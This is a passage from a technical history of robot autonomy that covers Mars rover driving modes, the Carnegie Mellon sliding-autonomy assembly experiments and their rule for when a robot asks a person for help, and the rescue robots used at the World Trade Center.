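| Way of driving | Who picks the path | Who looks for obstacles | Does the rover measure slip? | Top speed |
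|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Drivers | Drivers, in advance | No | 124 |
| Path selection | Rover, towards a goal | Drivers, in advance | No | 96 |
| AutoNav | Rover, towards a goal | Rover | No | 36 on clear ground, 10 among obstacles |
| Visual odometry | Drivers or rover | Drivers, in advance | Yes | 10 |
| AutoNav with visual odometry | Rover, towards a goal | Rover | Yes | 6 |

The drivers also called directed driving "blind" because the rover never checked the ground before driving onto it. Its software still checked readings such as tilt and motor current eight times a second, and stopped the rover if one crossed a limit.

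AutoNav (autonomous navigation) works in short steps. The rover takes pictures with two side-by-side cameras and calculates distances from the differences between the pictures. It turns the results into a map of 20-centimetre squares. Around each square, it scores a disc of ground slightly wider than the rover for slope, roughness and step height, and keeps the worst of the three scores. It then compares 96 possible paths, favouring those that lead towards the goal or need little change of steering. If even the best path is too risky, it looks in the opposite direction, and if that doesn't help, it stops.

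The computer ran at only 20 megahertz, so one pair of pictures often took two or three minutes to process, and the electronics used power the whole time. AutoNav recognised only shapes, so it could detect a rock or a drop but not soft sand. It also planned only a few metres ahead, so it could steer into a dead end.

Slip was a separate problem, because a rover normally estimates how far it has gone by counting wheel turns, and the estimate is wrong if the wheels slide or spin. At 100% slip, the wheels turn but the rover doesn't move. With visual odometry, the rover photographs the ground, moves no more than about 60 centimetres, takes another photograph and compares the two to work out how far it really went.

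The drivers could not always tell where the rover would slip. On one hill, Spirit reached 100% slip on a 16-degree slope. A few metres further on, it slipped only 20% on a 19-degree slope that looked the same.

Directed driving was quicker for the rover but took its drivers longer to plan, because they had to find every obstacle in the pictures and choose a path around it. With AutoNav, they could leave some of that work to the rover. In the first few months, preparing a drive of 20 to 40 metres often took them up to ten hours. Later, they could often prepare a drive of more than 100 metres in two to four hours. They also worked awkward hours, since rover drivers' shifts follow Martian time and start 40 minutes later each day, according to Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet*.

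### How the drivers chose

On flat, firm ground, the drivers usually prescribed the first stretch and left the rest to AutoNav. At Gusev Crater, where Spirit landed, the pictures were often good enough for them to prescribe up to 70 metres. Beyond that, they could not reliably make out dangerous rocks, and even a slight rise could hide several metres of ground behind it.

Biesiadecki and colleagues give an example in which a rover covers 50 metres in 25 minutes of directed driving, then another 20 metres in an hour of AutoNav. Covering the same 70 metres with AutoNav alone would have taken two to seven hours, or up to 12 with visual odometry added. Energy and temperature usually limited driving to an hour and a half or two hours a day, so combining directed driving with AutoNav was often the only way to get that far.

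Opportunity landed on a plain with almost no rocks, where the drivers could at first prescribe more than 100 metres of its route. Its longest run on the plains covered over 390 metres in three days, with 106 metres driven blind and 284 autonomously.

The main dangers for Opportunity were craters and small hollows, which were hard to see from a distance. In April 2004, the team updated the rover's software to compare its suspension angles with preset limits. If a wheel dropped into a hollow during a blind drive, the rover could stop, back up several metres and carry on with AutoNav. This was a simple kind of system-initiative control, although the drivers had written the rule. Unusually, the rover responded to difficulty by taking over more of the driving instead of requesting human help, because nobody on Earth could have answered in time.

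When drivers could see none of the terrain ahead, AutoNav was their only option. On its 109th Martian day, Spirit used AutoNav to drive over a horizon 50 metres away while descending from a crater rim. Pictures taken afterwards showed that the rover had avoided large rocks on slopes of up to nine degrees.

On steep slopes, the drivers relied on visual odometry. Using AutoNav as well would have taken about twice as long, so they marked "keep-out zones" around the obstacles they could see, and the rover stopped before entering one. A blind drive would have been safe for only 3 to 10 metres, because the rover might have slid into something. It would have taken less than ten minutes and left most of the day's driving time unused. Visual odometry was slow, but it let the rover cover 10 to 20 metres in one or two hours.

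They also used it to get close to a rock, since the rover's arm could examine a target only if the rover stopped within about 5 to 10 centimetres of the right spot. On a slope, the drivers wrote a series of conditional steps, such as moving another 10 centimetres if the rover was still more than 1.1 metres from the target.

Many drives combined driving modes. One of Spirit's drives through steep terrain included 1.5 metres of directed driving, 19 metres with visual odometry, 10.5 metres of AutoNav and half a metre of guarded motion, in which the drivers choose the path but the rover checks the ground and can stop the drive. On another day, a guarded move kept Spirit from driving into a rock. Such plans took a lot of work, and a day's drive in the hills could need several hundred commands.

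### Counting the distance

The two rovers probably did between a quarter and a third of their driving while detecting obstacles themselves, though the dates of the figures behind this estimate don't quite match. They had driven more than 2.7 kilometres this way by May 2005, and their combined total passed 10 kilometres within 21 months of landing, by about October 2005. Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues report in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* that Spirit had covered more than 4.5 kilometres by July 2005, although NASA had designed it to last only 90 Martian days.

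The share also depends on what counts as self-driving. The team grouped guarded motion with AutoNav because the rover checked the ground, even though a person had chosen the path. They classed some drives as "blind" even though the rover steered itself, because it did not look for obstacles. The figure therefore measures how often the rovers were responsible for spotting hazards, which is only one of the jobs a driver can hand over.

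Biesiadecki and colleagues say that operators preferred directed drives on easy ground mainly because the computer was slow, so the low share is not a sign of distrust. This was a change from 1997, when NASA landed Sojourner, the first spacecraft that could do some of its own driving. Its operators made little use of this ability, partly because they were generally cautious.

The record isn't enough to determine which way of driving is safer. AutoNav kept both rovers safe over the 2.7 kilometres it drove, but the drivers chose where to use it and usually placed the waypoints to avoid the worst ground. A fair comparison would have required sending the rovers over similar terrain in different modes, which nobody would do with the only two working rovers on Mars.

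Spirit's drivers showed how quickly people can learn from a single mishap. After the rover drove through loose sand and rocks, a potato-sized stone jammed in one of its wheels, and the team spent a week getting it out. More than 100 Martian days later, the drivers recognised similar ground and told Spirit to stop if it began to bog down. It stopped at over 90% slip, with several rocks about to fall into its wheels, and the drivers found another route up the hill. They could change their commands within days, whereas new rover software took months or years to write and test. Biesiadecki and colleagues expected faster processors to improve path selection, but thought rovers would also have to learn to recognise bad ground by its appearance before they could do most of the work alone.

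### If the rover drove as well as a person

*Advances in Robotic, Human, and Autonomous Systems for Missions of Space Exploration*, by Gross, Briggs and colleagues, describes a July 2002 exercise that gave some idea of what would happen if driving no longer limited what a rover could do. To simulate a rover of about 2020 that could follow high-level commands, the team used a person on an all-terrain vehicle loaded with cameras. Two geologists at NASA's Ames Research Center in California emailed the driver instructions to explore sites they had never seen near Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic. They viewed the pictures on a full circle of screens around them.

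The biggest unexpected difficulty was getting from one site to the next, partly because the aerial images and the maps used different coordinates. The geologists had handed over the driving, and during the moves, when they had no continuous pictures, they lost situation awareness and were unsure where they were. They became preoccupied with navigation and kept to a rigid plan, much like the team of an ordinary robotic mission, although the idea had been to explore as a geologist would on foot. The lack of pictures was one possible cause, but so were the short preparation time and the overcast weather. Gross and colleagues proposed sending frequent low-resolution pictures during the moves.

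NASA's K10 rovers posed a similar problem with a real robot. A K10 could drive itself over moderately rough ground at up to 90 centimetres a second, about 26 times as fast as Spirit's best directed speed. At that pace, a rover can go far off course before a shift ends, so a team supervising one on the Moon would want to monitor it as it drove.

*Real-Time Assessment of Robot Performance During Remote Exploration Operations* (Schreckenghost, Fong and colleagues, 2009) describes a June 2008 test of software that measured the performance of K10 rovers at the Moses Lake sand dunes in Washington State. The software calculated the measures from the robots' incoming data and displayed them on web pages during the drive. According to the team's companion paper, *Measuring Robot Performance in Real-Time for NASA Robotic Recon Operations* (2009), operators could consult the measures while supervising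 a robot that was working on its own, and the team could review them in a debriefing after the shift.

In *Measuring Performance in Real Time during Remote Human-Robot Operations with Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost, Milam and Fong (2010) tried to measure how effective and efficient a simulated lunar mission was when robots and operators could pass tasks between them. Measuring only the robot can be misleading when they share the work. If a rover stops for 20 minutes while an operator sorts out a problem, its own record shows only a pause, even though the operator was working. A rover that never stops may look efficient only because someone is constantly correcting it. The exercises with the K10 rovers were mainly about how to measure such operations, and they are not evidence that one level of autonomy works better than another.

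### Why teams hold back

A team that lets its rover do more on its own has to tell it more clearly what they want. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on the Mars rover Curiosity, six of whom also worked on its successor, Perseverance. They asked how scientists and engineers agreed on the next day's plan.

Agreeing took a lot of negotiation. The scientists started with a rough idea of what they might observe, and the engineers ran simulations to find out what was possible. The scientists then revised their requests as they learned the limits and heard what their colleagues wanted. The missions created several coordinating jobs months into operations, once the need for them became obvious. One interviewee said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication". Others described listening to several meetings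 at once, or working out compromises before an argument could start.

Chan and colleagues think this is a problem for research on autonomous planning, which often assumes that people can fully state their goals at the start. Remote Agent, for example, worked from a file of goals that its team had written in advance. If scientists discover what they want partly by comparing possible plans, a rover sent out of sight with a fixed goal may achieve it and still disappoint them. Its operators would also know less about its condition while it worked, so they would have to think through more possibilities beforehand.

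The interviews are good evidence of how the teams planned, since seven of the ten interviewees were veterans of Mars missions, but they covered communication between people. Chan and colleagues also argue, plausibly but without testing it, that operators will trust a system more if it assesses risks accurately and explains them clearly.

For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people from five aerospace companies in November 2023 about the reasons for limiting autonomy. Most were engineers who had become managers or executives. Some reasons were technical. Computers that can survive in space are still not very powerful, and several interviewees planned to keep more human control over a new robot until they had tested it in space. One expected to use data from an early, mostly human-controlled mission to develop autonomy for later ones.

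The interviewees disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One thought that autonomy for a one-off mission meant "spending $100 to save a nickel", and described people as the cheapest computers. Another, who worked on robots for servicing satellites, expected autonomy to pay for itself later, because a company would otherwise have to train staff for an event that rarely happens. These views are compatible if the companies differ in how often they can reuse the software. Spirit and Opportunity were unusual because they drove nearly every kind of terrain their software could handle and their drivers had work every day.

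Several interviewees trusted people less than they trusted the machine. One worried about an operator "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another said people in the industry want to feel they can take back control, even when that does not improve safety. One had given astronauts a part in an operation that did not need them, so that they would feel involved in a long mission. There were only five interviewees and almost none were operators, so the interviews are better evidence of how managers justify their choices than of how operators behave. Smith and colleagues recommend interviewing operators next.

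To build trust, one company let people abort its robot's operation, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. The managers of Deep Space 1 had also wanted a way to switch off Remote Agent, but their spacecraft could drift safely while they worked out what to do. A robot about to grab a satellite may be unable to stop safely.

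## When should a robot ask a person for help?

Spirit and Opportunity could not ask for help during a drive, because no answer could have reached them in time. Robots building a structure in Earth orbit could get an answer, but the person answering might be overseeing several teams of robots at once. Nobody can watch them all, so the robots need a way to decide when to interrupt.

A NASA-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University studied this problem in the laboratory. They were planning for kilometre-wide solar power arrays, which many teams of robots would assemble while a few operators on Earth supervised. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest account of the experiments.

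### Three robots and a square

In the group's first task, a crane hung a three-metre beam from a cable above two posts. One robot tracked the beam with cameras as it swung, and another grabbed it and fitted it to the posts. Brookshire, Singh and Simmons (2004), in *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams*, compared teleoperation and full autonomy on this task with sliding autonomy, the group's term for variable autonomy. The group then moved on to a harder job, building a square from four beams and four corner pieces, known as nodes. Three robots shared the work:

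- **The Roving Eye** was a wheeled robot with a pair of cameras on a mount that could turn and tilt. The other two robots had no cameras and relied on its measurements.
- **The Crane** lowered a hollow frame over a node to hold it still.
- **The Mobile Manipulator** was an arm on a wheeled base. It picked up each beam with an electromagnet and pushed the ends into the nodes.

The nodes stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so an unsupported node could roll away when the Mobile Manipulator pushed a beam into it. To build a side of the square, the Crane braced a node while the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of the beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, where the robots repeated the process. The parts had to line up to within half a centimetre and five degrees. The group stuck bar codes on every important object to make vision easier.

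The software resembled 3T, the NASA system that controlled the gas transfer in Houston, except that each tier could also exchange data with the same tier on the other robots. For example, the Roving Eye's skills sent positions directly to the Mobile Manipulator's skills, which used the positions to guide the arm. The group had not yet built the planner, so the tasks came in a fixed order. A robot that got stuck could retry the same action but could not look for another way to do the job.

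Over 24 runs without human help, the robots took an average of 7.3 minutes to build a side of the square and succeeded 75% of the time. If each side succeeds or fails independently, the chance of completing all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If failures tend to come together, perhaps because the cameras are badly adjusted that day, the chance would be higher, up to 75%. The estimate is also imprecise because 24 runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 53% to 90% per side, or 8% to 66% per square if the sides are independent.

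### Handing over half a task

The group divided nearly every task into an action part, which does the job, and a monitoring part, which detects failures and determines when the job is done. A person could take over either part and leave the other to the robots.

Docking a beam shows why a person might take over only the monitoring. The Mobile Manipulator was good at pushing beams into nodes, but the final gap between beam and node was about as small as the Roving Eye's measurement errors, so the software sometimes could not tell whether a beam was in place or had jammed. A person watching the video could use other clues and often judged this more reliably, without having to touch the controls.

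When the Roving Eye lost sight of a bar code, it searched blindly in a grid pattern. A person who understood the layout of the room could point the cameras where the code was likely to be, but couldn't easily tell when the software had recognised it. So the operator turned and tilted the cameras while the software drove the robot's base and checked for the code.

Both arrangements are shared control. If the person takes over both parts, the arrangement is traded control. Sellner and colleagues contrast their approach with a system by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in which the robot could ask the operator to interpret a sensor reading but always did the job itself. The software in Houston that prompted engineers for laboratory measurements worked similarly.

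Leaving the monitoring to the software also keeps the other robots coordinated with the operator. If an operator uses the Crane to brace a node, the Roving Eye watches the Crane. Once the Roving Eye detects that the node is secure, the Mobile Manipulator approaches with the beam without being told to. The operator can brace the node in any way that works, but doing an extra task first or undoing earlier work breaks the coordination, because the software cannot infer what the operator is trying to do.

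### Comparing two expected times

Sellner and colleagues wanted the software to estimate how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt, and how long if the human did, then choose the shorter. They rejected fixed rules, such as asking for help after two failed attempts, because no fixed rule can cover every exceptional case. The software makes the comparison when a task begins and again whenever it detects a failure. *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Sellner, Simmons and Singh, 2005) had introduced the models behind these estimates.

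The estimates depend on how many attempts have already failed, for two reasons. On this assembly task, one failure was a good predictor of another, and failed attempts often took much longer than successful ones. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

T(i, j) = the smaller of R(i, j) and H(i, j)

R(i, j) = p(i) × s(i) + [1 − p(i)] × [f(i) + T(i + 1, j)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the number of times the robot has already failed at this task, and j is the number of times the human has.
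- T(i, j) is the expected time to finish the task from this point, if the better choice is made at every step.
- R(i, j) is the expected time if the robot makes the next attempt, and H(i, j) is the expected time if the human does.
- p(i) is the robot's chance of succeeding on its next attempt, after i failures.
- s(i) is the average time that such an attempt takes if it succeeds, and f(i) is the average time if it fails.

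The robot either succeeds, which takes time s(i), or fails, which takes time f(i) and leaves the task unfinished, with i increased by one. The formula weights each outcome by its probability. H(i, j) has the same form but uses the human's success rate and times, and a failure adds one to j instead of i.

Because T appears on both sides, the calculation would never end without a stopping point, so the software stops where its records end. If the robot has never made an attempt after more than m failures, the software assumes that an attempt after m + 1 failures would certainly succeed and take as long as a successful attempt after m.

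Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has a 0.75 chance of docking a beam. It takes 7 minutes if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. A human always succeeds, in 11 minutes. If the robot goes first and the human takes over after a failure, the expected time is

0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × (10 + 11) = 10.5 minutes.

This is slightly less than 11, so the robot should try. Now suppose that it fails, and that its chance on a second attempt is only 0.4. The same sum gives

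0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × (10 + 11) = 15.4 minutes.

The human would still need only 11 minutes, so the robot should ask for help. The ten minutes it has just wasted don't affect the comparison, because they are lost whether the robot or the human continues.

The first attempt is only narrowly worthwhile. With these times, trying first saves time on average only if the robot's chance of success is above 10/14, or about 71%. In general, the threshold is f/(f + h − s), where h is the time the human needs, and s and f are the times the robot takes to succeed and to fail. The threshold is lower when the human is slower, so the robot should keep trying for longer before it asks.

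### Estimating what the operator can do

The software kept separate records for each operator and updated them during the work. For an experienced operator, it used the average of past times. An average would mislead for beginners, who are still getting faster, so the group tested several curves for predicting their next times. A logarithmic curve did better than a straight line, an exponential or a quadratic.

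On a logarithmic curve, an operator's time falls by the same amount whenever the number of attempts doubles. With invented numbers again, an operator who takes 20 minutes on the first attempt and 17 on the second would take 14 on the fourth and 11 on the eighth. This can't continue indefinitely, because the predicted time would eventually fall below zero. In practice, operators' times levelled off after about 15 to 20 attempts at a task, and the software then switched to the average.

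The group had hoped to run its main experiment with people new to the project, but after 14 hours of training, these novices were still three times slower than experts. In the invented example, a human three times slower would need 33 minutes. If a failure has lowered the robot's chance of success to 0.4, it should ask an expert for help, but with a novice it should try again first, because the expected time is then 28.6 minutes. It should ask the novice only if its chance of success falls below about 28%.

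The rule also needs a way to return control to the robot, because the operators rarely gave it up. The software set a time limit equal to the average time for the task plus a multiple of the usual spread in times, and designers could adjust the multiple. With a multiple of 2, an operator who averages 11 minutes with a spread of 2 minutes would have a limit of 15 minutes. When an operator ran past the limit, the software counted the attempt as a failure and requested control. The robot's own attempts had the same kind of limit.

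### Two operators and four ways of working

Because novices were too slow, the group used two project members as operators. Each built single sides of the square under three arrangements in random order: teleoperation, system-initiative control (the operator stepped in only when the robots asked) and mixed-initiative control (the operator could step in at any time). The group compared these runs with the 24 fully autonomous ones.

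The operators sat with their backs to the robots. They watched video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of the beam and node, and they steered with a knob that they could push, pull and twist. After each run they filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| Way of working | Trials | Average time per side | Success rate | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 24, without an operator | 7.3 minutes | 75% | None |
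| System-initiative | 16 per operator | 7.3 to 8.2 minutes | Above full autonomy for one operator, but not for the other | About half that of teleoperation overall, though one operator found it frustrating |
| Mixed-initiative | 20 per operator | 7.3 to 8.2 minutes | Generally between system-initiative and teleoperation | About half that of teleoperation |
| Teleoperation | 12 per operator | 12.2 to 15.2 minutes | 96% | Highest |

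Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, describe the result as nearly as fast as full autonomy and nearly as reliable as teleoperation. The gain in speed over teleoperation is convincing. Much of the teleoperated work took more than 800 seconds per side, and for the operator whose times Sellner and colleagues plotted, even the slowest run with some autonomy was much quicker than that.

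The evidence on reliability is weaker. Teleoperation failed in one of 24 trials, a 96% success rate, while autonomous operation failed in six of 24. If the two methods were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The success rates for the two intermediate arrangements come from 32 and 40 trials with two people who had helped develop the system.

The average times also leave out failed runs, which makes the less reliable methods look faster than they are. If a failed autonomous run took about as long as a successful one, and someone could clear up and start again, each finished side would take about 9.7 minutes instead of 7.3. That would still be faster than teleoperation. But in orbit there might be nobody to clear up, and a jammed beam could delay the whole structure.

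The two sets of trials also differed in how much attention the operators paid. In the system-initiative trials, the operators' screens were off and they worked on something else until they heard a call for help. In the mixed-initiative trials, they watched the robots constantly and were told to step in whenever they could finish part of the job faster. The higher success rate under mixed initiative may therefore come from being allowed to intervene, from watching, or from both. One operator took slightly longer on average under mixed initiative, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. Sellner and colleagues suspect that this operator was too eager and took over jobs that the robots would have finished sooner.

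Workload under system-initiative control differed sharply between the two operators. One reported a low workload, but the other found it frustrating, probably because the robots kept calling. The group had expected this mode to be the easiest, since the operator had nothing to do until called. An awkward side effect of the rule is that it gives the most work to the best operators. A very good operator might return to another job and be called again almost at once, while a weak one might get hardly any calls in a 15-minute run. NASA-TLX doesn't measure interruptions or boredom directly.

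For this reason, Sellner and colleagues recommend mixed-initiative control for highly skilled operators, who would get as many calls but have more control over their workload. They prefer system-initiative control where a few people must look after many teams, provided the robots can detect their own errors. In *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a later review of the project, Simmons, Singh and colleagues report more definitely that operators who did not have to monitor the team had much lower workloads. In the experiment with two operators, however, this was true of only one. The choice may also affect what operators notice. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* describes a later test in which letting a mobile robot start changes in autonomy lowered workload but reduced situation awareness.

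None of the trials compared the rule with a simpler one. Both intermediate arrangements used it to decide when to ask for help, so the results support having a person on call, but a fixed rule such as "try twice, then call someone" might have worked just as well. A fixed rule would be at the least disadvantage in conditions like these, where the tasks were similar from run to run and both operators were experts.

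### Failures that go unnoticed

A robot won't ask for help with a failure it hasn't detected. Sellner and colleagues use this to explain why one operator's success rate under system-initiative control was no higher than under full autonomy. The operator could fix a problem only after a robot asked for help, so if the robots detected few of their own failures, the operator had few chances to step in.

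How much a person can help depends on how many failures the robots detect. Suppose that the robots fail on 25% of sides and that a person can always fix a failure if called. If the robots detect every failure, every side succeeds. If they detect only half, 12.5% of sides still fail, and the chance of completing all four sides of a square is about 59%. A better rule for choosing between human and robot can't raise that figure, because the software doesn't apply the rule when a failure goes undetected.

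A robot cannot ask for help with a failure it does not detect. On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent sent no request for help when its executive deadlocked. In docking at Carnegie Mellon, the software sometimes could not distinguish a finished job from a stuck one. Having a person monitor the robot would help, but system-initiative control is meant to free people from that task. Sellner and colleagues say that mixed-initiative control is always the better choice if a system misses most of its own failures.

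### When the records mislead

The software can also choose badly because it assumes that the robot will succeed once its records run out. In the invented example, suppose that the robot has never made a second attempt after a failure. The software then treats a second attempt as certain to succeed in 7 minutes, and since the human would take 11, the robot tries again. If its real chance of success is 0.4, the expected time is 15.4 minutes, over four minutes longer than the human would take.

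Sellner and colleagues reply that with a reasonable amount of data, the software will seldom reach the end of its records, so the effect on the estimates is small. That is fair for a task the robots have done dozens of times, but less reassuring for a new structure or an unusual fault, where there are few records and help is likely to matter most. The rule can also get stuck favoring the human. If a few unlucky attempts make the robot look worse, the human gets the task from then on, and the robot has no chance to improve its record.

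The group found three further problems when they used the system. One is that an operator can't effectively refuse a task. If the operator hands it back, the software repeats the calculation, usually gets the same answer and returns the task. Changing the estimates would take many such exchanges. The group considered letting the operator force the robot to make the next attempt, or declare that they would not do the task at all.

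The software can also credit a person with work the robot did. Suppose the Mobile Manipulator pushes a beam most of the way in and gets stuck, and a person finishes the job in 30 seconds. The software records a failure for the robot and a very fast success for the person. It may then predict that the same person will dock an entire beam almost as quickly, and ask for help too soon. Sellner and colleagues suggested basing each party's expected times on the other's failures as well as its own.

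The software also doesn't account for what the operator is already doing. It can ask one person to help with several tasks at once and estimate the time for each as if the person could start immediately, so robots wait in a queue. The obvious remedy is to add the waiting time to the estimate of how long the person will take. The estimate should also include the time an operator needs to understand the situation after looking away, which the group measured in a separate experiment. On a team with several people, the robots also have to decide whom to ask. *Sliding Autonomy for Peer-To-Peer Human-Robot Teams* (Dias, 2008) lists setting priorities among team members as one of six abilities such teams need, and illustrates the six with a treasure hunt.

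The software can also have trouble taking control back from a person. According to Simmons and colleagues, the software assumed that the person had completed exactly the task it had requested. But the person might have given up, gone on to do the next task too, or left a beam in a position the robots could not work with. The researchers concluded that the software would have to track the operator's actions and infer the operator's intention to resume smoothly.

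### Mistakes that cost more than time

The rule minimises time, so it counts a failure only as a delay. In the invented example, letting the robot try first saves half a minute on average, and the robot fails a quarter of the time. If each failure also causes damage that takes more than two minutes to repair on average, the saving disappears and the human should go first. If a failure can destroy a beam that has no replacement, comparing times is almost irrelevant. The equations leave out the possibility that the job becomes impossible, which is how the failed teleoperation runs ended.

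Sellner and colleagues recognised this and considered adding the costs of labour, equipment and repairs, but left it for future work. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) later built the cost of human help into the decision. Their system, described in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, also learns how competent it is at each level of autonomy. They tested it on robot delivery and autonomous driving problems.

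*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) also allows for bad advice. After a failure, a robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. In the worked example, a question adds 3 penalty units and a wrong repair adds 10. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts on its own diagnosis. If its diagnoses are right 80% of the time, it should act without asking, because the expected penalty is 3.0 rather than 4.8.

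Whether a robot should ask for help depends heavily on the penalty for asking. When the penalty is 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its diagnoses are right at least 82% of the time. At 6 units the threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. A designer who wants a robot to ask more often can therefore lower the penalty, for instance with a display that lets the operator answer at a glance, without changing the robot's skill.

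A robot can also learn from experience when help is useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a robot's alert policy on records of earlier missions, using how much the robot explored after a person stepped in and how well it was progressing alone. In simulated and physical user studies, the alerts improved performance and reduced the operators' workload. The method is close to the Carnegie Mellon idea of comparing the person's and the robot's records, but it uses progress instead of time. It may also have a similar problem assigning credit, since a robot that does well after someone steps in might have done well anyway.

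All these methods depend on the robot estimating its own ability realistically. In the example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a robot that is right 40% of the time but believes it is right 80% of the time will go ahead with its own repair, at an expected cost of 7.0. Asking a person would have reduced the expected cost to 5.4.

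## What did rescue robot operators struggle with at the World Trade Center and in Miami?

People teleoperated all the rescue robots at the World Trade Center in September 2001 and in a disaster drill in Miami on 30 November that year. Unlike the assembly robots at Carnegie Mellon, these robots could not call for help. The records of the two events show where operators needed help, but not whether variable autonomy would have provided it.

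Murphy had argued for variable autonomy in rescue work before either event. Her laboratory at the University of South Florida had worked with a county fire department since 1999. In *Mobility and Sensing Demands in USAR* (2000), Murphy and her colleagues discussed what robots might do in a collapsed building and their need for adjustable autonomy.

Trials at a rescue training site gave a better idea of which jobs software might take over. In *Workflow Study on Human-Robot Interaction in USAR*, Casper and Murphy (2002) describe how certified rescue workers directed two types of robot up stairs, through dark and cluttered rooms, and down vertical shafts. They identified two routines, stairwell search and topological search, that software could partly or fully automate. Topological search relies on how spaces connect instead of on a measured map. The rescue workers rated the robots above their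 existing methods for searching rooms and exploring shafts, but not for searching stairwells, even though that was one of the two routines software could automate.

### On the rubble pile

The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a new organisation led by a retired army officer, John Blitch, coordinated the robots in New York. Four teams, from Murphy's university, the US Navy and the robot makers iRobot and Foster-Miller, worked there while survivors might still be found. The first members arrived on the evening of 11 September, but the Navy team had to wait for flights to resume and arrived three days later.

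According to Murphy, the teams used only three models on the pile between 11 and 21 September. Two, the micro-Tracs and the micro-VGTV, were 4.5-kilogram robots for inspecting pipes and air ducts that received power and commands through a cable, or tether. The micro-VGTV could change shape to raise its front end and climb. The third model, the Solem, was a 15-kilogram bomb-disposal robot that operators controlled by radio. Murphy's group also had a larger "mother" robot to go with its small ones, but the damage was too severe to use it, according to SpaceNews' *Robot “babies” go where rescue workers and dogs cannot*.

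The small robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole could see only about 2 metres in. Many pole cameras melted in the first hours, when rescuers pushed them into spaces that were still on fire.

The robots' main job was to find a way down. The towers had collapsed into dense steel with few gaps above street level, and rescuers expected any survivors to be in the basement. One robot got from the street down to a boiler room and found a promising space, but its tether tangled in steel reinforcing bars as it came back up. Rescuers propped up the opening, went in to check the space themselves and collected the robot on the way.

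Rescuers called out the robots eight times but used them only four times, to search eight voids. If each void took the average of just under seven minutes, the robots searched for less than an hour in total. Murphy thinks rescuers could have used them more, since many task forces had never heard of such robots or expected the much larger ones that bomb squads use. But the robots were used so little mainly because there were few places to search. The rescue teams themselves often spent a whole 12-hour shift without being allowed onto the pile.

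According to an EHS Today report on a talk by Murphy, the robots found about ten sets of human remains, but a map in her article marks roughly half as many.

### How the robots got stuck

Rescuers chose the Solem only once, when a crane opened up a network of tunnels and they had 20 minutes to explore it before the crane had to resume work. A person could have crawled in, but getting the safety permits would have taken longer than that. The Solem was much faster than the other two models.

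During the run, the robot flipped over, and the operators pulled it upright with its safety rope. The radio link cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes in, the link failed completely while the robot was returning, about 10 metres from the entrance. The operators tried to drag the robot out, but the rope broke and they never got it back. AAAI, the association that ran the annual rescue contests, reported that the antennas had shorted against a reinforcing bar. Murphy concluded that robots need enough intelligence to recognise such a problem and free themselves.

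The loss of the Solem is a good argument for system-initiative control, because an operator cannot take over a robot that has stopped receiving commands. If the Solem had backed up a few metres by itself, it might have moved its antennas off the steel. But nobody tried this at the World Trade Center, and the software would also need to distinguish a broken antenna from a weak signal.

Other failures were mechanical. On the night of 18 September, two operators from a group of nine took two robots into a void at Tower 2, and both robots broke down within 13 minutes of searching. Two members of the group went back to the convention centre, four miles away, for a spare robot and used its parts to repair the other two. On another robot, a metal rod jammed between the track and the body. Heat is thought to have softened one rubber track until it came off.

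The operators also had trouble driving. On average, a robot spent 8.9% of a run stranded on top of a piece of rubble or in the wrong shape for the ground. Robots often rolled over something or got caught on an obstacle just outside the camera's view. Operators struggled to judge whether the robot had enough room overhead. The Solem could project a grid of laser light to help them judge depth, but the grid was hard to interpret. Thermal cameras were useless because the whole pile was hot.

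On runs with the tethered robots, experienced operators spent about 10% of the time adjusting the headlights. This made almost no difference because the camera compensated automatically. The operators knew that, but told researchers they were trying anything that might give them a better view.

Each tethered robot also needed a second person to handle the tether. In each drop, or visit to a void, this person pulled the tether an average of 7.75 times to stop it from tangling and another 9.25 times to help the robot climb or go deeper, which comes to more than two pulls a minute. By Crandall and his colleagues' measure of neglect tolerance, the crew could therefore have left these robots alone for less than half a minute, even if software had done all the steering. Radio control would not have removed the job, since the radio-controlled Solem still needed a safety rope.

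Software already existed for some of the other problems. An earlier iRobot model, the Urban, could detect when it had flipped over and right itself. A year before the attacks, researchers had also used the Urban to demonstrate software that detected skin colour, heat and movement. But they could not easily transfer the software to the Urban's successor, the Packbot, which the teams had brought to New York. Federal task forces rejected the Packbot for use on the pile anyway, because it was obviously still a prototype.

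### What the videotapes could show

Most of these figures come from videotapes. Murphy's team recorded the robot's view on every run, but someone taped over the two runs from 12 September. The police did not allow filming of the surroundings, so almost no pictures show where the robots entered or what was around them. A researcher can use the remaining tapes to time how long a robot was stuck, but may not be able to see what it was stuck on.

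The counts are also small. Murphy reports an average of 0.25 collisions per drop, which could mean one collision in four drops or two in eight. That average describes what happened that week but is a poor guide to how often rescue robots collide in general.

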